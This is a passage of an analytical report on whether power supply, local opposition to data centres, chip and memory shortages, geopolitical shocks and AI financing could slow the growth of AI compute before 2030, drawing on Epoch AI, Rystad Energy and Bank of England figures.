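400,000,000 watts / 220,000 processors ≈ 1,800 watts per processor

One gigawatt of IT power, meaning power for the computing hardware alone, would run about 550,000 processors, including each one's share of the surrounding computing equipment. If the gigawatt also has to cover cooling and electrical losses, the number falls to between 390,000 and 460,000, because a data centre typically needs 1.2 to 1.4 times its IT power in total.

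Later chips will do more computing per watt. Colossus 2 already has the computing capacity of about 1.1 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips, with 946 MW of IT power.

### Power for the largest training runs

At 946 MW, Colossus 2 was the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026. By November, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle had overtaken it with about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The order could be wrong, since one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4. Bengio and colleagues project that the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4–16 GW. That is four to 17 times the IT power of Colossus 2, or three to 12 times its total power if cooling adds 40%.

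The projection comes from work by Epoch AI and EPRI. They expect training compute to keep growing four- to fivefold a year, while chips become more efficient and training runs get longer, which spreads the computing over more days. If compute grows 4.5-fold, efficiency improves by 40% and training runs lengthen by 15%, the power needed grows each year by a factor of:

4.5 / (1.4 × 1.15) ≈ 2.8

The historical rate was 2.2, and the final forecast uses a range of 2.2 to 2.9. The range describes how much power developers will want. Epoch AI did not model in detail whether that power could be supplied, and warns that the upper end may not be feasible by 2030.

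Bengio and colleagues still think that power will probably not prevent compute from growing at its recent rate before the end of the decade. This is because they expect the power infrastructure being built in the United States, and the connection of data centres in different regions, to support training runs of about 10 GW. That comfortably covers the lower part of the range but is well short of 16 GW.

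Construction so far also supports the lower part of the range. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, a single site would reach 4 GW in mid-2028 and 16 GW in early 2030. But the largest site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, will have only about 2.3 GW when completed in 2028. The five largest planned sites total 9.1 GW, split among rival companies. Developers could still announce larger sites, but they have little time left to apply for new grid connections that would be ready by 2030. A 4 GW training run in 2030 looks achievable, probably across two or more sites, but a 16 GW run looks unlikely unless construction speeds up a great deal.

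### How much construction is slipping

Announcements are a poor guide to how much data-centre capacity companies will build. BIC Magazine reports that US developers had scheduled 12–16 GW for delivery in 2026, but only about 5 GW was under construction. Developers have announced 300 GW for 2027–2030, while Rystad Energy expects 121 GW. Rystad also expects slow construction to delay nearly a third of the capacity it forecasts for 2027 and 2028 beyond the planned year. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, adds that shortages of skilled workers and equipment threaten even projects backed by the biggest technology companies.

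A site that opens a year late delays the computing it would have provided, but the growth can then resume. For power to halve the growth rate of compute, as in the earlier projections of time horizons, delays would have to keep getting longer or projects would have to disappear altogether. Even Rystad Energy's lower figure implies adding about 30 GW a year, and the whole world had about 30 GW of AI data centres at the end of 2025. (Rystad Energy counts all data centres, so not all of the new capacity would be for AI.)

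According to the headline of TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*, the shortage could halt the AI boom by 2030. The headline is based on a report by the insurance broker Howden, which found that data-centre demand had grown by 19% a year and the grid by 2%. Demand is therefore growing about ten times as fast as supply, but it is not ten times as large. Data centres now use about 5% of the grid's capacity, so 19% growth in their demand would take up about 1% of capacity, or about half of the grid's annual growth. This is still a serious problem, since other customers need more power too and the data-centre share is rising, but it does not mean that construction is about to stop.

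### Voters against data centres

People who live near proposed data centers are also delaying projects. They mostly object to rising electricity bills, water use and air pollution. In the second quarter of 2025, local opposition blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth an estimated $98 billion, according to Data Center Watch figures cited by the IEA. The delayed projects may still go ahead.

In April 2026 Port Washington, a small city in Wisconsin, held the country's first referendum against data centres. About two-thirds of voters chose to restrict future projects (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*). More local measures followed in the November elections. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 in ten states. Other counts are slightly higher, but all list Harwood, North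 Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, as the industry's only win.

Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of voters rejected data-centre development, and that all the other places either banned construction or halted every planned facility. The latter claim seems exaggerated. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counted at least six outright bans, but some measures were narrower. For example, voters in Wilmington, Ohio, rejected zoning changes for four pieces of land, and a Kansas measure banned only data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

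These votes cover a tiny part of the country, and a developer can usually look for another town. But they give local politicians a reason to refuse projects. In Piqua, Ohio, voters banned data centres and removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a project for Meta. Opposition appears widespread in national polls. In an August Heatmap survey, 75% of Americans opposed data centres in their own communities.

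State governments could slow construction much more than towns could. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* describes a campaign to have Ohioans vote in 2027 on a constitutional amendment banning data centres above 25 MW. Ohio is one of the country's largest data-centre markets, and the ban would cover even data centres a thirtieth the size of Colossus 2. Maine's legislature passed a pause on construction until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it.

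Among the big markets, Texas has done the most to restrict new data centres. Its environmental regulator stopped issuing permits for them in September and resumed on 17 November. Its grid operator has approved no new large data-centre connections since August. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised another pause on permits from January, which developers would not be able to avoid by generating power on site, according to Rystad Energy.

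Even so, Rystad Energy estimates that a new Texas pause lasting until September 2027 would delay only about 3 GW, which the US would add in about five weeks at the company's forecast pace. If the pauses went on for another year, US capacity at the end of 2029 would be about 170 GW instead of 177 GW. The effect is small because half of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 is already under construction or has a roof, and only 16% of the planned capacity that Rystad Energy expects still needs approval. Opposition therefore matters more for sites that would open around 2030 or later, which still need approval. A national pause could have a larger effect, but it depends on whether governments choose to slow AI down.

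### Ways round a shortage

Companies can get more computing from limited power by using better chips. Leading AI chips do about 40% more computing per watt each year. If a company could get no more electricity but kept replacing its old chips with new ones, its compute would grow 1.4-fold a year and take almost seven years to increase tenfold. At the recent pace of 4.5-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 18 months. Better chips would keep compute growing without additional power, but far too slowly to sustain the trends behind most early AGI forecasts.

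Software has improved faster than hardware. Google reported that the energy used for a typical text prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. But companies have used such savings to run more demanding tasks. The IEA estimates that an agent reasoning through several steps uses around 50 watt-hours per task, compared with about 0.3 or less for a simple text answer.

Data centres can also get connected sooner if they agree to use less power when the grid is under strain. Grids are built to meet the highest demand of the year, so they usually have spare capacity the rest of the time. Such an agreement suits a training run that can pause for a few hours better than a service that customers expect to answer at once.

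A company that trains a model at several sites doesn't need to find all the power in one place. Each site works on part of the data, and the sites regularly exchange updates to the model's weights over fibre-optic cables. Google DeepMind has already trained models across more than one campus. Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. Each site would need about 830 MW, less than Colossus 2 already has. Epoch expects companies to build sites of several gigawatts first, presumably because training in one place is simpler. Spreading the work helps where the local grid is weak, but it can't solve a national shortage because every site still needs its own grid connection.

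Building abroad offers limited help. Europe's grid queues are at least as long as America's, and gas power there costs much more. The Middle East has plans for almost 10 GW, but most of its giant projects are at a very early stage, and a war has made the region riskier to build in. China has supported its data centres with public policy, but it lacks comparable chips. Huawei's large site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026). Data-centre capacity in India and Southeast Asia is growing quickly from a small base.

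The most ambitious proposal is to put data centres in orbit, where they would have almost continuous sunlight and avoid local opposition. When SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, Musk predicted that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years. Google's researchers were more cautious and thought that launch prices might fall far enough to make orbital data centres competitive by the mid-2030s. Google planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027 as part of its Project Suncatcher.

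Data centres in orbit are physically possible, but they would have to be enormous. Sunlight in orbit carries about 1.36 kilowatts per square metre, so solar panels that convert 30% of it would need about 2.4 square kilometres to produce one gigawatt. The chips would turn nearly all of that power into heat, which the satellites would have to radiate into space because there is no air or water to carry it away. A flat radiator at 60°C gives off at most about 1.4 kilowatts per square metre from its two sides, so the radiators would add another 0.7 square kilometres. To train models, the satellites would also have to fly close together and exchange data very quickly. Broken chips would be hard to replace. Data centres in orbit might matter in the 2030s, but they are very unlikely to relieve an electricity shortage before 2030.

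### What a shortage would limit first

A weak grid at one site limits the largest training runs first, because they need thousands of chips to work closely together. Serving customers is much easier to spread across sites. A company can answer one person's question in Ohio and another's in Norway without coordinating the two sites.

A general power shortage would probably affect customers before it affected the most important training runs. Epoch AI estimated that AI's power use was split about equally between training, experiments and inference, while the IEA says the balance has already shifted decisively towards inference. On either estimate, a company could protect its next model by diverting power from other uses. It could free chips for training almost immediately by raising prices, limiting free use or withdrawing energy-intensive features such as video generation. Doing this for long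 would reduce the revenue it needs to pay for the next data centre.

Inference also includes running the agents that companies use for their own research. If AI is to speed up its own development with thousands of automated researchers, they will need power at the same time as customers, experiments and training runs. During a power shortage, a company could keep its largest training run on schedule and still make slower progress towards AGI because it had to run fewer automated researchers.

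## Chip factories and the shocks that could interrupt them

In 2024 and 2025, AI companies usually found power harder to get than chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. By May 2026 chips were harder to get. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the world's AI chips, and its head, C. C. Wei, has said that the bottleneck is "TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption". The main shortage still varies by company. Late in 2025 Microsoft was mainly short of energy, while OpenAI's executives said early in 2026 that their shortage had shifted from power to chips.

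### How an AI chip gets made

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips but leave most of the manufacturing to others. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes the manufacturing process. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print circuits with features smaller than a virus onto silicon discs called wafers. Each machine weighs about 165 tons and takes 12 to 18 months to deliver.

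TSMC runs the machines in clean rooms because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. The finished wafers are cut into logic dies, which do the calculations. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is a stack of memory dies that supplies data fast enough to keep the logic dies busy. TSMC then joins the logic dies and the memory on a common base, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC's version of it is CoWoS. The packaged chips then go into servers for data centres.

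A chip cannot ship if any part is missing. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers* notes that a packaging shortage can delay deliveries even when the dies are ready. Manufacturing also takes time, so a factory shutdown reduces chip sales only after a delay. Epoch AI accounts for this lag when it estimates production.

### Memory was the scarcest part in late 2026

The main bottleneck in chip production has shifted several times. In 2023 it was packaging, and in 2025 it was packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the four largest chip designers used about 90% of the world's supply of each, but only 12% of its advanced logic dies. They could get more logic dies by outbidding phone makers, but very little packaging or HBM was left to buy.

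By the spring of 2026 logic chips were scarce too, at least those from TSMC's 3-nanometre factories, which make the newest AI chips. CNAS reports that these factories went from running at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 to around 100%, partly because TSMC delayed maintenance. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. Packaging had become "tight but easing", though analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because of packaging limits.

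Since then the outlook for logic and packaging has improved more than the outlook for memory. Wei said in April that supply would catch up with demand in 2027. In October TSMC promised enough CoWoS capacity to meet customers' needs, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Memory makers expect a much longer wait. According to Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026), SK Hynix warned in October that the shortage could last through 2030, and it has already signed long-term contracts for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. Samsung has allocated all the HBM4, its newest memory, that it will make in 2027. The Russian site CNews reports that Samsung expects the shortage to get worse next year and continue into 2028.

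Memory production is hard to expand because a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, and each new generation of AI chip carries more of it. Memory makers also invested too little. They were losing money in 2023 and 2024 and cut spending on new factories just as AI demand took off. They had reasons to be careful, since repeated booms and busts have cut the number of significant producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. Wei has admitted to being "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real.

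Memory makers gain from warnings of a shortage, which encourage customers to sign long contracts. According to Kim's *AI spending surge could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage, KB Securities warns*, the brokerage estimates that Samsung and SK Hynix have less than ten days' worth of inventory, but the same analysis also called both companies' shares far too cheap. Prices are better evidence of a shortage, and some types of ordinary memory rose more than 600% in 2025. Meta has also decided to keep older data centres running longer because it can't get new servers quickly enough.

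CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* forecasts that SK Hynix's planned factories will not ease the memory chip shortage before late 2027. Analysts cited by Maruccia in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* think HBM supply will cover only about 60% of demand at the end of that year. United Daily News reports that TSMC, which makes logic chips, plans to start production at its second Arizona factory in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of schedule, and at a new 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2028. Once companies have built enough factories, they may run short of machines to put in them. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argues in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that the supply of ASML's lithography machines will be the main limit on AI compute by 2030.

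### How fast compute is growing

Despite these shortages, sales of AI compute are still growing quickly. Since 2024, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been about 2.5 times that of a year earlier, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. Nvidia was then bringing its new H100 chip into mass production, and its sales of the H100 and the closely related H200 rose from about 57,000 in the first quarter to 422,000 in the fourth, according to Epoch AI. Sales could not keep growing that fast from a larger base.

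Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Customers may also have been waiting for Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, which had not yet appeared in the company's sales figures in July. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped computing power equivalent to two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the amount in the second.

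Some of the growth comes from better chips. Since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, Epoch AI (2026) estimates, so spending has to grow only about 1.7-fold to produce the rest:

2.5 / 1.49 ≈ 1.7

In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues assume that the number of chips doubles every nine months, and project that it will grow from 20 million to 200 million by the end of 2028. That is probably far too many, because computing power is doubling at that rate, not the number of chips.

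The leading AI companies have been adding compute faster than the chip supply has grown. Epoch AI reports that spending on compute is rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Most AI compute probably goes to other users, so the leading companies can take a larger share each year. Eventually, though, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI points out that the total would then have to grow faster to keep model scaling on trend, and companies already spend almost $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure.

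The capacity of all AI chips sold to date to run agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while their raw computing power rose 2.6-fold. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, says Epoch AI estimated how many requests a chip could handle at once if each agent had already built up 262,000 tokens of context and had about 1,000 new ones to process. The chip has to hold all that context in memory and keep reading it back, so the size and speed of its memory and its links to other chips matter as much as how fast it calculates.

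Nvidia's Blackwell chips are especially good at running AI agents. They provide half of the world's raw AI computing power but about 73% of its capacity for agents. A GB300, one of the newest Blackwell chips, has the agent capacity of eight H200s. The advantage may be smaller in practice, since a GB300 running the model Kimi K3 reached only about half of the estimated throughput.

This extra growth will probably fade. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, and total capacity cannot keep growing 4.6-fold if the additions grow only 3.3-fold. The gain per chip from the GB300 to Rubin is also smaller, at about 2.2 times. Demand may be growing faster than supply, and Epoch AI warns that a shortage of compute for long agent tasks is probably near.

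### Why bigger projects take longer

Even without an accident, growth may slow because larger projects take longer to complete. Epoch AI argued in a 2025 essay that this would happen soon. Investors could in theory pay for a thousandfold increase in compute at once, but because nobody knows whether it would pay off, they are more likely to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next one. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers did not believe it could be done.

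The wait depends on the lead time, which is how long it takes from planning a project to having the new model in use. Each larger scale brings in something slower to build:

| What the company has to do | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
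| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Expand an existing chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead times grow by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the essay assumed this would grow 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would own a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. Longer lead times would delay that to about 2035.

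Epoch AI gets the five-year delay, to 2035, by letting the waits accumulate as compute grows. If each tenfold increase simply pushed the date back by a year, the cluster would arrive around 2032, because a trillion dollars is less than two tenfold increases above $15 billion. Epoch AI is also unsure how large the effect is, and says each tenfold increase might add only four months.

The slowdown could also be smaller for other reasons. Elon Musk's company built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money. A government that treated AI like the Manhattan Project could pay to shorten almost every step, and investors would not have to wait for a finished product if benchmarks became good predictors of a model's earnings. But the essay may have missed some bottlenecks, such as training enough construction workers. Its argument is also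 about a company's total compute, so for a year or two a company could still increase its largest training runs fivefold a year by giving them a bigger share of its chips.

Construction since 2025 has gone faster than the essay assumed. OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling each year, compared with the 2.2-fold annual growth in the essay. From the same starting point, the faster rate would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster in 2029. The essay projected that Meta would finish its Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects the site to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Large sites open in phases, so the two dates may refer to different stages. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

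It is too early to dismiss the argument, though, because the leading companies have only just reached the scale at which chip factories matter. Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, and the table lists the expansion of existing factories at around $30 billion. Memory and 3-nanometre wafers are scarce because factories take years to build, which is the reason the essay gives. If lead times are going to slow the growth of compute, the slowdown should appear in chip sales in 2027 and 2028.

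### What a halt in production would do

An accident or a war could interrupt this growth much more suddenly. The effect would depend mostly on how long the interruption lasted.

Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute in use and new chips multiply the total by 2.5 each year. Over the next four quarters, data centres would add about 26, 32, 41 and 51 units, ending the year with 250. Now suppose that all AI chip production stops for the first quarter. Data centres still receive the chips that were already on their way, so the gap appears in the second quarter, when 32 units fail to arrive. If the factories then return to their planned output, the year ends with 218 units:

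250 − 32 = 218

If a three-month halt removes 32 units of compute in a year when the total would have grown from 100 to 250, compute grows 2.2-fold instead of 2.5-fold and reaches 250 units a little under two months late. A year later, the same 32 units are missing from what would have been 625, a gap of about three weeks' growth. The delay shrinks because production keeps growing. If the halt also stopped companies from expanding their factories, every later delivery would come three months late, and the delay in compute would stay at three months.

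A long interruption is far worse. If 90% of production disappeared for three years and the surviving factories could not expand, the total would rise from 100 to about 131, compared with about 1,560 on the old trend.

### Earthquakes and the Iran war

Earthquakes have so far caused only short interruptions. In April 2024 Taiwan had its strongest earthquake in 25 years, with a magnitude above 7. TSMC said more than 70% of its machines were working again within ten hours and estimated the loss at about NT$3 billion, roughly half a percent of a quarter's revenue. A quake directly under Tainan, where TSMC makes most of its 3-nanometre chips, could do much more damage. If it wrecked lithography machines, TSMC might have to wait more than a year for replacements. But TSMC has factories in several Taiwanese cities, so one earthquake is unlikely to destroy them all.

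The Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026, threatened chip production by putting supplies of helium and fuel from the Persian Gulf at risk. Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers. Before the war, Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium, as a by-product of natural gas, and shipped it through the Strait of Hormuz. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy and generates more than 40% of its electricity from imported gas, much of it from Qatar.

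Chip production kept rising even though fuel became much more expensive. Heffernan (2026) reports in *The State of the AI Market in Wartime* that oil reached $113.88 a barrel on 27 October and that European gas had reached about three times its pre-war price a week earlier. TSMC's revenue grew by about 16% in dollars between the second and third quarters, and in October the company raised its sales forecast for the year. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's chips in the third quarter than in the second. Samsung blamed the memory shortage on larger, more complicated chips, not on missing supplies.

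The war did not cause a large fall in the supply of AI chips in its first seven months, whatever its effect on helium and fuel prices. Chipmakers can afford to pay far more for both, because a finished AI chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars. A longer or wider war could still cause a physical shortage of either, which would be harder to solve by paying more. Higher fuel prices also make data centres more expensive to run, particularly those that burn gas on site.

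### A blockade or war over Taiwan

China claims Taiwan as its territory, and a conflict there is the shock that could delay AGI the most. Dario Amodei counts it among the main reasons powerful AI might take more than ten years.

A blockade would first disrupt the factories' imports. Taiwan stores less than two weeks' supply of liquefied gas, so power cuts could begin within weeks, and TSMC also relies on imported chemicals, spare parts and memory. Finished chips are small enough to export by air if aircraft can still fly. If a blockade lasted a few months and left the factories intact, the effect might be close to that of the lost quarter in the earlier example, plus the time needed to clean and restart the machines.

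A war that destroyed or permanently disabled the factories would be more like the three-year example. Epoch AI estimates that a new leading-edge factory would take four to five years to build, and companies would have to build it without many of the engineers who know TSMC's processes. They would also all be ordering machines from ASML at the same time.

Some alternatives to Taiwan's factories already exist, and more are planned. TSMC's first Arizona factory already makes 4-nanometre chips, and the company has announced five more there as part of a $165 billion investment. Its second Japanese factory is due to start producing 3-nanometre chips in 2028. Intel is preparing a rival form of chip packaging for customers' 2027 products, and CNews reports that large American AI customers have chosen Samsung's 4-nanometre process. Losing Taiwan's output would therefore do less damage in 2029 than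 in 2027. But customers have booked the entire output of TSMC's fourth Arizona factory before construction has begun, so there is no spare capacity to replace Taiwan's.

If AGI still required much more compute than companies already had, war would probably delay it by years. War would not make AGI impossible, because people in several countries know how to build chips and governments would have strong reasons to pay for new factories.

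### Export controls and tariffs

Governments can also restrict chip supply by law. The United States has limited the export of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023. In April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, then loosened them later that year. These rules take effect within weeks, but a government can reverse them just as quickly.

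Export controls mainly change who gets the chips. In March 2026, when uncertainty about the rules held up sales of the H200 to China, Nvidia moved the TSMC capacity it had reserved for that chip to Rubin, which OpenAI and Google had already ordered. CNAS, which supports the controls, concludes that every chip sold to China is one fewer for American companies. That is roughly true while factories are full, but less so if supply catches up. For now the controls slow Chinese developers and may slightly help the American companies that are closest to AGI.

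Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Despite export controls, smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s.

Controls on chipmaking equipment take effect more slowly than controls on chips, but they last longer. A Chinese company that cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines cannot make up for them by smuggling in small shipments of chips. It has to develop its own machines or use older ones. Huawei, which relies on a separate manufacturing chain because of these controls, made only about 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025. China can retaliate by restricting exports of materials. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which chipmaking machines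 contain, but suspended them within weeks as part of a truce with the United States.

Tariffs are a smaller threat, because they raise the price of chips without closing any factory. If a 25% tariff applied to every AI chip and buyers bore the whole cost, a fixed budget would buy 20% fewer chips. At its recent rate, sales growth would make up the difference in about three months. While chips are scarce, a tariff might not reduce the number sold, since other buyers are waiting. Some companies would pay the higher price, and others would put the chips in data centres abroad. The United States has so far avoided imposing heavy tariffs on its own AI industry. When President Trump put a 25% tariff on some advanced chips in January 2026, he exempted those meant for American data centres.

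### Chips that are already running

The chips already in data centres would keep working through any of these shocks. If Taiwan stopped producing chips tomorrow, AI companies could keep training and running models on the chips they had. They could also rent or buy more from other users, who probably hold most of the chips already installed.

Existing chips would remain useful for years. Developers have kept publishing leading models trained on a given chip for a median of 3.9 years after its release. They moved on because better chips had become available, not because the old ones had failed, so they would presumably use chips for longer if there were no replacements. But some chips would fail each year, and without new ones the total would slowly shrink.

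Losing chips that are already running, by contrast, has an immediate effect and hurts their owner far more than the rest of the world. At the end of 2025, the installed total was equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. At the recent rate of growth, it would have passed 30 million by autumn 2026. Colossus 2 has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. If a fire or an attack destroyed it, the world would lose about 5% of its AI compute, and new chips would replace that in roughly three weeks. Musk's company would lose one of the largest training sites in the world and would have to compete for replacements with customers who had reserved their chips years in advance.

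## Whether the money could run out

Companies now spend far more on AI than they earn from it, so growth in compute depends on investors and lenders who expect much larger revenue later. A financial crash could stop companies from buying more AI chips, though existing chips would keep running.

### What the companies spend and earn

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, most of which goes on chips and data centres. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Bank of America estimates that the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

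These companies used to pay for their data centres out of profits from advertising, software and shopping, but that is no longer enough. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) cites a Reuters analysis which found that the same four companies and Oracle generated a record $542.9 billion in cash from their businesses in the first nine months of the year, while their capital spending doubled to $556.9 billion. In the third quarter, Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left after its investments, while Amazon was $33.5 billion short, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

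The AI labs earn much less than this, though their revenue has grown very fast. Anthropic's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. By the end of October 2026 it was $81 billion, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises US$81.3 billion in record IPO*. In the third quarter the company made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion.

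OpenAI's revenue has stalled, at least for now. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) puts its annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI expects to spend about $278 billion more than it earns between 2026 and 2030.

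OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualised revenue of about $131 billion, less than a fifth of what the four cloud companies are investing this year. The cloud companies also sell computing to thousands of other customers, and Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39% in a year. But some of the cloud companies' revenue comes from the two labs, so adding it to the labs' own sales would count the same money twice.

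Companies fill the gap by borrowing and selling shares. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months. Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta about $95 billion. Companies also keep some of the cost off their balance sheets. Meta, for example, owns only 20% of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost $41 billion. Other investors are paying for the rest, and Meta will rent the buildings starting in 2028 and 2029.

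The labs have promised to spend far more money than they have. Anthropic has committed nearly $900 billion to computing, and OpenAI about $750 billion by the end of the decade.

### How a circular deal works

In circular financing, a supplier helps pay for its customers' purchases. Nvidia's arrangement with CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, is an example.

Nvidia owns about 10% of CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips. In September 2025 Nvidia also agreed to buy $6.3 billion of CoreWeave's computing capacity, taking whatever CoreWeave could not rent to anyone else. As Ha explains in *Global AI industry faces 'Nvidia taper tantrum'*, this made CoreWeave's future income more certain, which helped it borrow. CoreWeave can then spend the borrowed money on more Nvidia chips. Nvidia counts those purchases as revenue, which supports its share price and gives it more money to invest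 in customers.

If enough AI companies rent the chips, CoreWeave repays its lenders and everyone involved gains. If too few do, Nvidia takes three losses at once: it loses a buyer for its chips, its stake in CoreWeave falls in value, and it has to pay for computers that nobody else wants.

Nvidia's promise covers only a small part of CoreWeave's obligations. CoreWeave has more than $66 billion of debt and leases, according to Globes' *החששות מבועה וההשוואה ל-2008*, though it also has contracts worth more than $130 billion. Even so, the yield on its 2031 bonds passed 16% in October, a level that usually means investors fear a default, as Minevich (2026) notes in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*.

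A circular deal can still reflect real demand. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. At least half of that $30 billion must come from other sources, and Anthropic now has many paying customers. Circular deals exaggerate demand most when the buyer has little other income.

Estimates of how much of the industry Nvidia supports differ. Foroohar, in *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*, puts its financing of customers at just under $700 billion, compared with $1.3 billion at the network equipment maker Cisco in March 2001. The two figures probably don't measure the same thing, because Nvidia's support includes share stakes, purchase promises and guarantees, while the Cisco figure covers lease debt. One guarantee, on an Ohio data centre that OpenAI will lease, is worth up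 to $105 billion. An analyst at the bank UBS estimated that Nvidia could quickly take more than $50 billion out of the market if it became more cautious. The UBS estimate is a better guide to the immediate danger, since Nvidia pays nothing on a guarantee unless the tenant stops paying.

### The Bank of England's warning

On 26 November the Bank of England warned in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank thinks this raises the risk that trouble in one market will spread to others.

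The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of bonds this year, about 8% of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings. These companies owe more than $4 trillion, including commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Much of this is for future purchases and rent, and Alphabet alone has promised $924 billion of purchases. The Bank also suspects that AI companies now borrow enough to push up interest rates for everyone else.

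In July, the Bank of England said investors were betting on widespread and profitable use of AI, successful construction, and easy access to finance, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). It also estimated that a crash in AI shares could reduce British output by up to 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026).

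The Bank of England said in November that AI investment had supported global growth and that the British financial system had coped well with recent market swings. It did not predict a crash, and because its job is to protect that system, it had no reason to say what a crash would do to AI research.

### The market fall of November 2026

AI shares were already falling in October, when quarterly results showed how much the cloud companies were spending. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet together lost almost $900 billion in market value.

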